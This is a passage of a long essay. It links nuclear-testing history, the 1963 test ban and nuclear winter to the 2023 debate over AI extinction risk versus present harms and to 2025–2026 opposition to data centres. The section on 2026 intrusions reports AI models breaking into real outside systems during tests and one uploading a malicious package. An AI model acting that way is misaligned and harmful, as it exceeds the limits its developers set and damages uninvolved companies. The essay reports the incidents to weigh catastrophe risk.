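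A ban that left out underground tests would avoid the problem, because countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside. The United States had suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev accepted one on 2 July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow then needed only ten days to agree on a text, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Agreement came in 1963 because the Soviet position had changed. Alarm about fallout cannot explain the timing, since people had been alarmed for most of a decade.

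The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was one reason for the change. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war and wanted to reduce the tension. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between them and persuaded Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, which Khrushchev praised. Public fear of war after the crisis seems to have mattered less. Smith found that by April 1963 only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s.

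Khrushchev also wanted to spend less on weapons and more on living standards. His alliance with China was breaking down, and a treaty would isolate the Chinese, who were about to test a bomb and would not sign. He worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy also wanted to stop their spread, since he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. He told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

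Environmental concern about fallout only partly explains the treaty. Stone doubted that public opinion alone would have produced it, and the timing supports him. Fallout put testing on the political agenda, and without concern about it there would have been much less reason to want a ban that allowed underground tests. The dispute over inspections ruled out a complete ban, while Cuba, China and the cost of the arms race made Khrushchev willing to accept a partial one.

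### What the military received in return

The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963. To get the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy had promised an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, better monitoring of other countries and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that the treaty would prolong America's technological lead. He also described plans to increase the number of missiles from about 500 to more than 1,700 by 1966. When a senator asked whether the treaty would save money, General Curtis LeMay replied that the military budget would probably go up.

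Boyer points out that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* confirm this but also make the comparison less striking.

| | Tests, 1958–1962 | Tests, 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 172 | 75 |
| All countries | 368 | 337 |

The earlier period includes nearly three years in which the United States held no tests. Soviet testing fell by more than half between the two periods, and the world total fell slightly. But the treaty did not stop weapons development. American engineers used underground tests to perfect missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological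 blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

### Boyer's explanations for the loss of interest

Boyer asked why Americans stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons while the arsenals kept growing. Magazines published far fewer articles on the subject after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Boyer takes these two figures from different surveys, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but his other evidence also suggests a decline.

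Boyer argues that two popular explanations cannot account for why interest in nuclear weapons was high in 1960 and low in 1965, because both causes were present throughout the period. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought that people deaden their feelings to live with the prospect of annihilation, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and the arms industry.

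Boyer then offers several explanations of his own. The first is that the danger seemed smaller because relations with the Soviet Union improved and a series of treaties gave an impression of progress, even though they removed few weapons. Boyer accepts that feeling safer was partly reasonable, because the risk depends on how likely leaders are to use their weapons as well as how many they have.

The weapons also became less visible. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds and little fallout, the government talked less about civil defence, and memories of Hiroshima faded. Strategists used acronyms and gave missiles reassuring names such as Minuteman. Film-makers and novelists lost interest in nuclear war.

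Boyer thinks that hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy partly offset fears of the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s, promised that atomic energy would bring cheap electricity, medical advances and abundant food. The United States had 37 nuclear power plants by 1973.

Nuclear strategy also became harder to follow and more comforting. A small group of experts developed it with computer models and secret data, and few outsiders felt able to argue with them. Their theory, deterrence, was that neither side would attack if each could destroy the other in retaliation. On this view a large arsenal helped prevent war, so reducing it no longer seemed urgent.

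Boyer's last explanation is the Vietnam War and the student movement known as the New Left. In a 1969 poll on the country's most important problems, 63% of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war. When SANE's board met in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that the war had to come first until it ended.

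The New Left had its own reasons for neglecting the bomb. Many of its members had started out in the campaign against testing but came to dislike SANE, which excluded communists in 1960 after a senator accused it of harbouring them. Students for a Democratic Society, the largest New Left group, assumed that the officials running the country were rational enough to avoid nuclear war. Its organisers in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

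### Which explanations fit the dates

The decline in public interest began very soon after the treaty. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the public had turned to other matters. The major American escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, the nuclear power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and McNamara gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967. These developments probably helped keep interest low, but they came too late to have started the decline.

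The remaining explanations are that war seemed less likely and that visible fallout disappeared. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (1979) supports the first, finding that conciliatory events reduce people's fear of war and belligerent ones increase it. But in Smith's figures this fear had already dropped by April 1963, several months before the treaty, while the campaign was still active, so losing fallout as an issue seems to have mattered too. The two effects are hard to separate because the treaty removed the fallout and improved relations at the same time.

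Writers who disagree about the treaty's value mostly accept that it weakened the movement. Stone thought that support disappeared once babies' milk was safe. Kimball and Boese say that the treaty's success reduced the pressure for a complete test ban, which diplomats did not finish negotiating until 1996 and has still not come into force. Campaigners who win support by pointing to a local harm risk losing that support if someone removes the harm but leaves the larger danger in place. This could happen to campaigns against data centres too.

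None of this shows that concern about fallout took attention away from nuclear war. During the fallout campaign, concern about both was high, and the same organisations worked on both. Attention to nuclear war fell after the fallout problem had been largely solved. The Vietnam War is a better example of one concern displacing another, and some activists regretted the shift at the time. But the war was already killing thousands of people, and it's hard to argue that they should have ignored it.

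### Wittner's case for the treaty

Wittner, judging the treaty over a much longer period than Boyer could in 1984, sees it as a turning point. He argues that it showed the two sides could agree to limit nuclear weapons, and so made later agreements possible. These included the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the limits on strategic missiles in the 1970s and the treaties from 1987 onwards that eliminated or reduced whole classes of weapons. He credits these treaties, unilateral cuts and popular pressure with reducing the world's stock of nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500. He notes that only nine countries have the bomb today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

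The spread of nuclear weapons is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that it would stop a determined country, which could still test underground. India, which had signed the treaty, tested underground in 1974. China did not sign, and it tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American security guarantees to allies probably did more to limit the number of nuclear powers.

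Wittner's argument about precedent is more convincing, since later negotiators could point to an agreement that both sides had kept. But the precedent took a long time to produce disarmament. The missile limits of the 1970s allowed each missile to carry more warheads, and the world's arsenals kept growing for more than 20 years after 1963. Wittner accepts that popular pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major concern. He and Boyer can both be right, because the treaty helped diplomacy and weakened the movement that had pushed for it.

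The treaty also clearly succeeded in reducing fallout, as it was designed to do. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the countries responsible for most of the fallout had stopped. It is difficult to show that this success prevented a better agreement. Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection in July 1963, so a complete ban was not available then, and holding out for one would have left the negotiators with no treaty to sign.

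### The freeze campaign and nuclear winter

Public concern returned around 1980, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In a poll for TIME's *America's Fretful Mood*, taken nearly a year into Ronald Reagan's presidency, 63% of Americans saw a real chance of a nuclear war somewhere within five years. The new freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

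In his later book *Fallout* (1998), Boyer describes this as the third wave of nuclear fear, after those that followed Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests. Fresh fallout was a major public issue only in the second wave. People ignored nuclear war for long periods but became interested again when it seemed likely, so Stone was wrong to suggest that they ignore a catastrophe unless it also threatens them personally in some smaller way.

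In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere and leave the ground dark and cold. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C. A 100-megaton attack on cities could also cause severe cooling. This cooling, which they called nuclear winter, meant that people in countries far from the war could starve.

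Sagan promoted the theory of nuclear winter widely in the press and on television. Powell examines how that campaign drew on an existing fear of nuclear apocalypse, which the freeze movement and the television film *The Day After* also reflected. Nuclear winter has since come up in arguments about AI. It also makes it harder to rank environmental harm below catastrophe, because the environmental damage itself would kill most people.

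The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out heat from the oceans and the winds that would spread it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which critics called "nuclear autumn". They still thought that the disruption to farming could kill more people than the explosions would.

Modern models have made the theory look more serious again. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that sunlight would heat the soot and lift it above the rain that could wash it out, so the cooling would last for years. In their largest case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people after a war between the United States and Russia.

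The main uncertainty is how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a Los Alamos team modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove, and that the effect on climate would be small. Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had assumed too little fuel for the fires. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, as physicists did with atmospheric ignition.

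The freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which critics called "Star Wars", and Boyer thinks this undercut the movement by offering the public another way to feel safe. The number of nuclear warheads in the world kept rising until 1986, when by most estimates it peaked at about 70,000, compared with somewhat more than 30,000 when diplomats signed the test ban in 1963.

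## The 2023 extinction statement and the dispute over present harms

Campaigners against nuclear testing mostly treated fallout and nuclear war as parts of one problem. In the public argument about AI that grew rapidly in 2023, the people most worried about present harms were largely separate from those most worried about extinction, and many saw the other group as a rival for attention.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the chief executives Sam Altman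 of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, extended the nuclear comparison by calling for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before they created the bomb. Those conversations are an awkward model because, although physicists checked whether a bomb might ignite the air, their 1939 warning to Roosevelt was about a German bomb, and later appeals by Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard had little effect. Hendrycks also said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but the first treaty to limit testing came 18 years after Hiroshima.

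According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make it easier to discuss the most severe AI risks, at a time when people were already discussing a broad range of them, and to show how many experts took the most severe ones seriously. The signatories did not rank extinction above AI's present harms, and the press release called it crucial to address harms that people already felt. Critics objected mainly to the effect they expected the statement to have on public attention, and to some of the signatories.

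### Replies from researchers on present harms

The dispute had started two months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter ignored harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models.

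Lazar, Howard and Narayanan answered the May statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger instead depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict, more urgent harms should come first. These two cases leave out a danger that is some years away but takes years to prepare for. The physicists at Berkeley studied atmospheric ignition three years before the Trinity test, and they were right not to wait. Lazar and colleagues partly allow for this, because they also want institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones.

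They also objected that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do sooner whatever a rogue AI might do. This objection is harder to answer, but it is a reason to worry about a different catastrophe, and it does not justify putting bias or water use ahead of catastrophe in general.

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in it. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

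Swoboda and colleagues are not persuaded. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms, and that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the statement alongside the executives. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter. Their reply about investment seems right, but the one about executives is weaker, since a varied list of names does not show whom ministers listened to.

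### The argument for putting catastrophe first

The statement itself contains no argument for dealing with catastrophe before present harms. A reasonable version of one has four premises:

1. Size: an AI catastrophe would do far more harm than AI's present harms do.
2. Probability: it is likely enough for its size to matter.
3. Irreversibility: people could not recover from it or learn from it.
4. Limited attention: effort spent on one danger is effort taken from the other.

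The case for putting catastrophe first is strong if all four premises are true. The premise about size is the easiest to accept, at least if harm is measured in deaths, since extinction would kill about eight billion people. But a count of deaths leaves out much of what Gebru and colleagues complain about, such as lost income or unfair treatment.

Most of the disagreement is about probability. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes this as one of the roots of the conflict. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while people in AI ethics mostly think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström,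 2024) accepts that if Whittaker is right, there is a strong case for moving the resources spent on this risk elsewhere.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that *Nature*'s editors could not have known enough to dismiss the danger. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

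The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and nobody has said what would count as one flight for AI. A familiar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, although no theory supports those estimates. Price's rule shows that catastrophe deserves serious attention but not that it should come first, and Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

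Extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason to act early. Congress could compensate some of the people who became ill downwind of nuclear tests, but compensation would be impossible after an extinction. Present decisions about AI can also be hard to undo. Bristow and colleagues note that both camps worry about design flaws that become harder to fix once companies have built on them.

Critics of the 2023 statement also assume that attention is limited. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) relies on this assumption to argue that talk of extinction will draw people away from more pressing problems. If attention is not a fixed quantity, there is less reason either to put catastrophe first or to ask people to stop talking about it.

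### An invented example

Simple numbers show how much depends on probability. Suppose, purely as an invention, that one harm from a technology kills 1,000 people every year. The same technology might also cause a single event that would kill a billion people, and *p* is the chance of that event at some point in the next ten years. The expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, are then

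steady harm: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

single event: *p* × 1,000,000,000

The expected deaths are equal when *p* is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. At any higher probability, the event has more expected deaths than the steady harm.

Expected deaths alone are not enough to determine where effort would do the most good, because one danger may be much easier to reduce. Suppose a given sum of money would prevent half of the steady harm but would cut the probability of the event by only one hundredth of its value. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the money would save 5,000 people if spent on the steady harm and 100 in expectation if spent on the event. The event would have to be 50 times as likely, at 1 in 2,000, for the money to do equal good. Lazar and colleagues make a similar point when they say that people can reduce present harms now. But nobody knows how much a given sum would do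 to prevent an AI catastrophe.

A concern for fairness also changes the result. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety with utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest total good, and AI ethics with giving priority to people already badly off. Someone with the second view might count each death from the steady harm twice because that harm falls on the poor.

| Assumption | Probability at which the two dangers rank equally |
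|---|---|
| Expected deaths only | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths from the steady harm count double | 1 in 50,000 |
| The steady harm is easier to reduce, as above | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 |

Even the last of these is far below the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Anyone who accepts an estimate like that for the next ten years will still rank the event first, but at a chance of one in a million the steady harm ranks first on every line of the table.

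Averaging the estimates does not settle the matter. If half of a group says 1 in 1,000 and the other half says 1 in 10 million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which is only half the higher figure. The sceptics could reasonably object that this lets the most alarmed people decide the result.

Doubling is also a crude way to represent fairness. The poor would die in the catastrophe as well, so concern for them does not always favour putting the steady harm first. And some obligations do not depend on how dangers rank. The Army, for example, owed the Ratliffs a warning about the Trinity fallout in their drinking water.

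### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

The invented example treats the two dangers as separate, which Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack see as the real mistake. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, they argue that comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack repeats early Cold War thinking and leaves out what scientists learned later. They would rather compare AI with the complex, worldwide disruption of nuclear winter. In their view, AI is already disrupting society through disinformation, polarisation and mass-produced fake media.

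Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a fuller account of how such damage might lead to catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" picture, a very powerful system causes one abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" picture, smaller harms build up and interact, weakening institutions, markets and public trust, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Some of today's social harms would then be early stages of a catastrophe, and reducing them would be one way to prevent it.

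Experts' own worries also span the two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the choices of 272 experts who were asked to pick their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities each got 21.6%. Random choices would have given each item 12.5%, so the experts did favour some concerns over others, but they were far from agreement.

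Nuclear winter is a poor model for a catastrophe that builds up from many small harms, because it would have a single large cause, nuclear war, and could be prevented by preventing that war. Climate scientists can also estimate how much cooling a given amount of soot would cause, whereas Kasirzadeh does not try to say how much social damage would be too much. The accumulative view also supports giving higher priority only to harms that weaken society as a whole, which might include disinformation but probably not the water use of one data centre.

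### Testing the distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to AI's present harms. Häggström, a mathematician who admits to leaning towards the AI safety side, argues that it could instead increase it. If the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, more for one field means less for the other. But alarm about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's effects generally, including bias or privacy. Häggström also found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. On the safety side, Hinton considers being displaced by a superior intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but says that people need to confront bias urgently.

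In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

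The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. The last column gives *p*-values, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that an effect is not just chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
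| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one of each kind. In the first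 experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, as one would expect from Häggström's idea of a spillover.

Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi's title slightly overstates their results, because failing to find a consistent effect doesn't prove there is none. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. Most importantly, participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas someone with a budget has to choose between them.

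Surveys on the 2023 statement suggest that the concerns competing with it for attention were mostly outside AI. In a first survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers and, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, categorised the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed.

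| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

The other priorities were usually nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some people dismissed the risk of extinction from AI but worried about governments or companies misusing it, yet few treated AI's present harms as the more urgent cause. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, which they thought was exaggerated. The analogy may therefore have reduced support for the statement, although Rethink Priorities notes that people who reject the comparison may still want action on AI.

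Agreement also varied a lot between groups. In a July 2023 poll with the same wording, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

### Funding and legislators' time

The experiments and surveys cannot show whether funding or a legislature's timetable changes. A foundation might move its grants from work on bias to work on extinction risk even if the public stayed equally worried about both. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the findings of Hoes and Gilardi as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less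 visible.

Häggström describes a preliminary study of the attention and resources that AI ethics received after the open letters of 2023. By several measures, both grew substantially during the rest of the year. This growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction severely crowded out AI ethics. But interest in all AI topics was growing at the time, and AI ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

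Governments' choices give mixed evidence on whether concern about extinction distracted from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth was about AI's effects on society. The *International AI Safety Report* later narrowed its scope, which is the kind of change that critics feared, though it left the dropped topics to other bodies. To show distraction, a researcher would need evidence that officials had planned to work on a present harm and gave it up because of concern about extinction. Other experiments have addressed the separate question of which harms move people to act.

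### Intrusions and faster progress in 2026

Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Much of the argument for giving priority to present harms relied on this kind of contrast between documented damage and thought experiments, which had become much less sharp by the end of 2026.

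*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google had too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

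These incidents are evidence that capable models can act outside the limits their developers intended, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. The usual argument for loss of control also requires an AI to pursue its own goals and resist correction. These models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

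Lazar and colleagues had assumed that runaway AI was some way off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that on mostly software tasks this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

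Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe also assume that it will speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can only partly check this estimate because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative from publication.

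None of these findings gives a probability of extinction, and a model that writes software for 27 hours may be far from able to overpower anyone. But they make it hard to defend the very low estimates that would put present harms first in the invented example, and they mean there is less time to prepare if the danger is real. The intrusions were also a present harm to the companies whose systems the models entered. A laboratory that properly isolates its tests protects such companies and gains practice in containing more dangerous models.

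## Opposition to data centres, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, while researchers argued about whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, residents of almost every American state and several other countries tried to stop companies from building data centres near them. They objected mainly to the centres' use of water, electricity and land. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think this opposition focuses on the wrong problem, but others see it as a good way to slow AI down.

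### The argument about river water

One way to dismiss complaints about AI's water use is to compare AI with the Manhattan Project. The reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs, drew cooling water from the Columbia River. Someone who found out about Hanford in 1944 and objected to its use of the river would have overlooked the bomb, which mattered most. On this argument, people who object to AI's water use are likewise overlooking the chance of an AI catastrophe.

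This is a fair criticism of anyone who surveys all of AI's dangers and ranks water first. But most people at a council meeting want to know whether their wells will run dry, and pointing to a larger danger doesn't answer that question. People who fished in the Columbia had good reason to ask about Hanford's waste, even if the bomb would have frightened them more. The example also makes the complaint look sillier than it would have been, because the water Hanford returned to the river was hot, chemically treated and radioactive.

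Hanford's reactors also could not run without water from the river. If objectors had cut it off, the United States would have had no plutonium bomb to drop on Nagasaki. The Army would never have allowed that in wartime, but a complaint about something a project needs can threaten the whole project, whatever the reason for it. AI companies need land, power and planning permission, and in peacetime local people often have some say over these.

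Most people who expect AI to become dangerous also expect companies to run much more of it, which would take much more electricity and probably more water. Today's figures are therefore a poor reason for them to dismiss AI's use of resources as small.

### How much water and electricity the centres use

Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes figures from the writer Andy Masley, who thinks people greatly overstate the problem. Masley estimates that all US data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, or about 0.2% of the 132 billion gallons the country consumed daily. Most of those centres mainly served the internet, not AI. He estimates that AI used as much water as it takes to support the lifestyles of 25,000 Americans, at 422 gallons each a day. That comes to about 10.6 million gallons a day, or about a twentieth of what all the data centres used.

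Other estimates are several times higher or lower because they count different uses of water. Fordham Now's *A Fordham Focus on AI* cites an estimate by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that power plants used 211 billion gallons in 2023 to generate electricity for data centres. The laboratory estimated that the centres themselves used about 17.5 billion gallons. The table converts these totals to daily amounts and compares them with Masley's figure for national consumption.

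| Water counted, US data centres in 2023 | Gallons a day | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| At the data centres only | 48 million | 0.04% |
| Masley's estimate | 200–250 million | 0.15–0.19% |
| At the power plants that supplied them | 578 million | 0.44% |

Even the largest share is below 0.5%, so Masley is right that data centres are not using up the country's water. But 2023 was early in the rush to build data centres for AI, and a national share does not show whether a particular town has enough water for one.

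Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues have argued that AI's water use gets too little attention. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) estimated that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could have evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water in Microsoft's American data centres, and projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres worldwide in 2027. Withdrawal means all the water taken from a source, and power plants return most of what they take, so this projection is not comparable with Masley's consumption figures.

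Ren and colleagues more usefully point out that the water needed for the same computing varies by time and place, depending on the weather, the cooling system and the local power supply. Cutting carbon emissions can conflict with saving water. A company that shifts work to sunny hours to use solar power may be running its machines when cooling them evaporates the most water.

A data centre's water use can look small in a national comparison and still matter to people who share its supply. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 to learn what Google was planning, according to the activist magazine Waging Nonviolence. They found that its proposed data centre would take 2 million gallons of drinking water a day from a supply already under severe strain. That is about a hundredth of Masley's estimate for all US data centres, and equals the water footprint of fewer than 5,000 Americans.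 It is also more than ten times the total that Ren and colleagues estimate was used to train GPT-3.

Masley's critics and defenders can therefore both be right, though calling the whole issue fake goes too far. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues instead that the issue appeals to people because it lets them condemn AI without a difficult debate about copyright or jobs. That may describe some of the argument online, but people's motives for raising the issue don't affect how much water an aquifer holds.

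Data centres place a bigger demand on electricity than on water. The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory estimated that they used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, roughly five times the share that Oak Ridge used at its wartime peak. Again, most of that electricity was not for AI. Fordham Now reports that data centres' electricity use, apparently worldwide, rose from 250 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 400 in 2024.

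Ireland's grid is under much more strain. Data centres used 23% of the country's electricity in a recent year, up from 5% a decade earlier, and forecasters expect 31% by 2034. In 2021 the grid operator stopped connecting new ones around Dublin because it feared blackouts.

In mid-2026, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each began new efforts to defend their water use, according to Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026). They pointed to recycled water, new cooling technology and projects to replenish supplies. Some of these measures could greatly reduce local harm without reducing the amount of computing.

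### Polls, moratoria and elections

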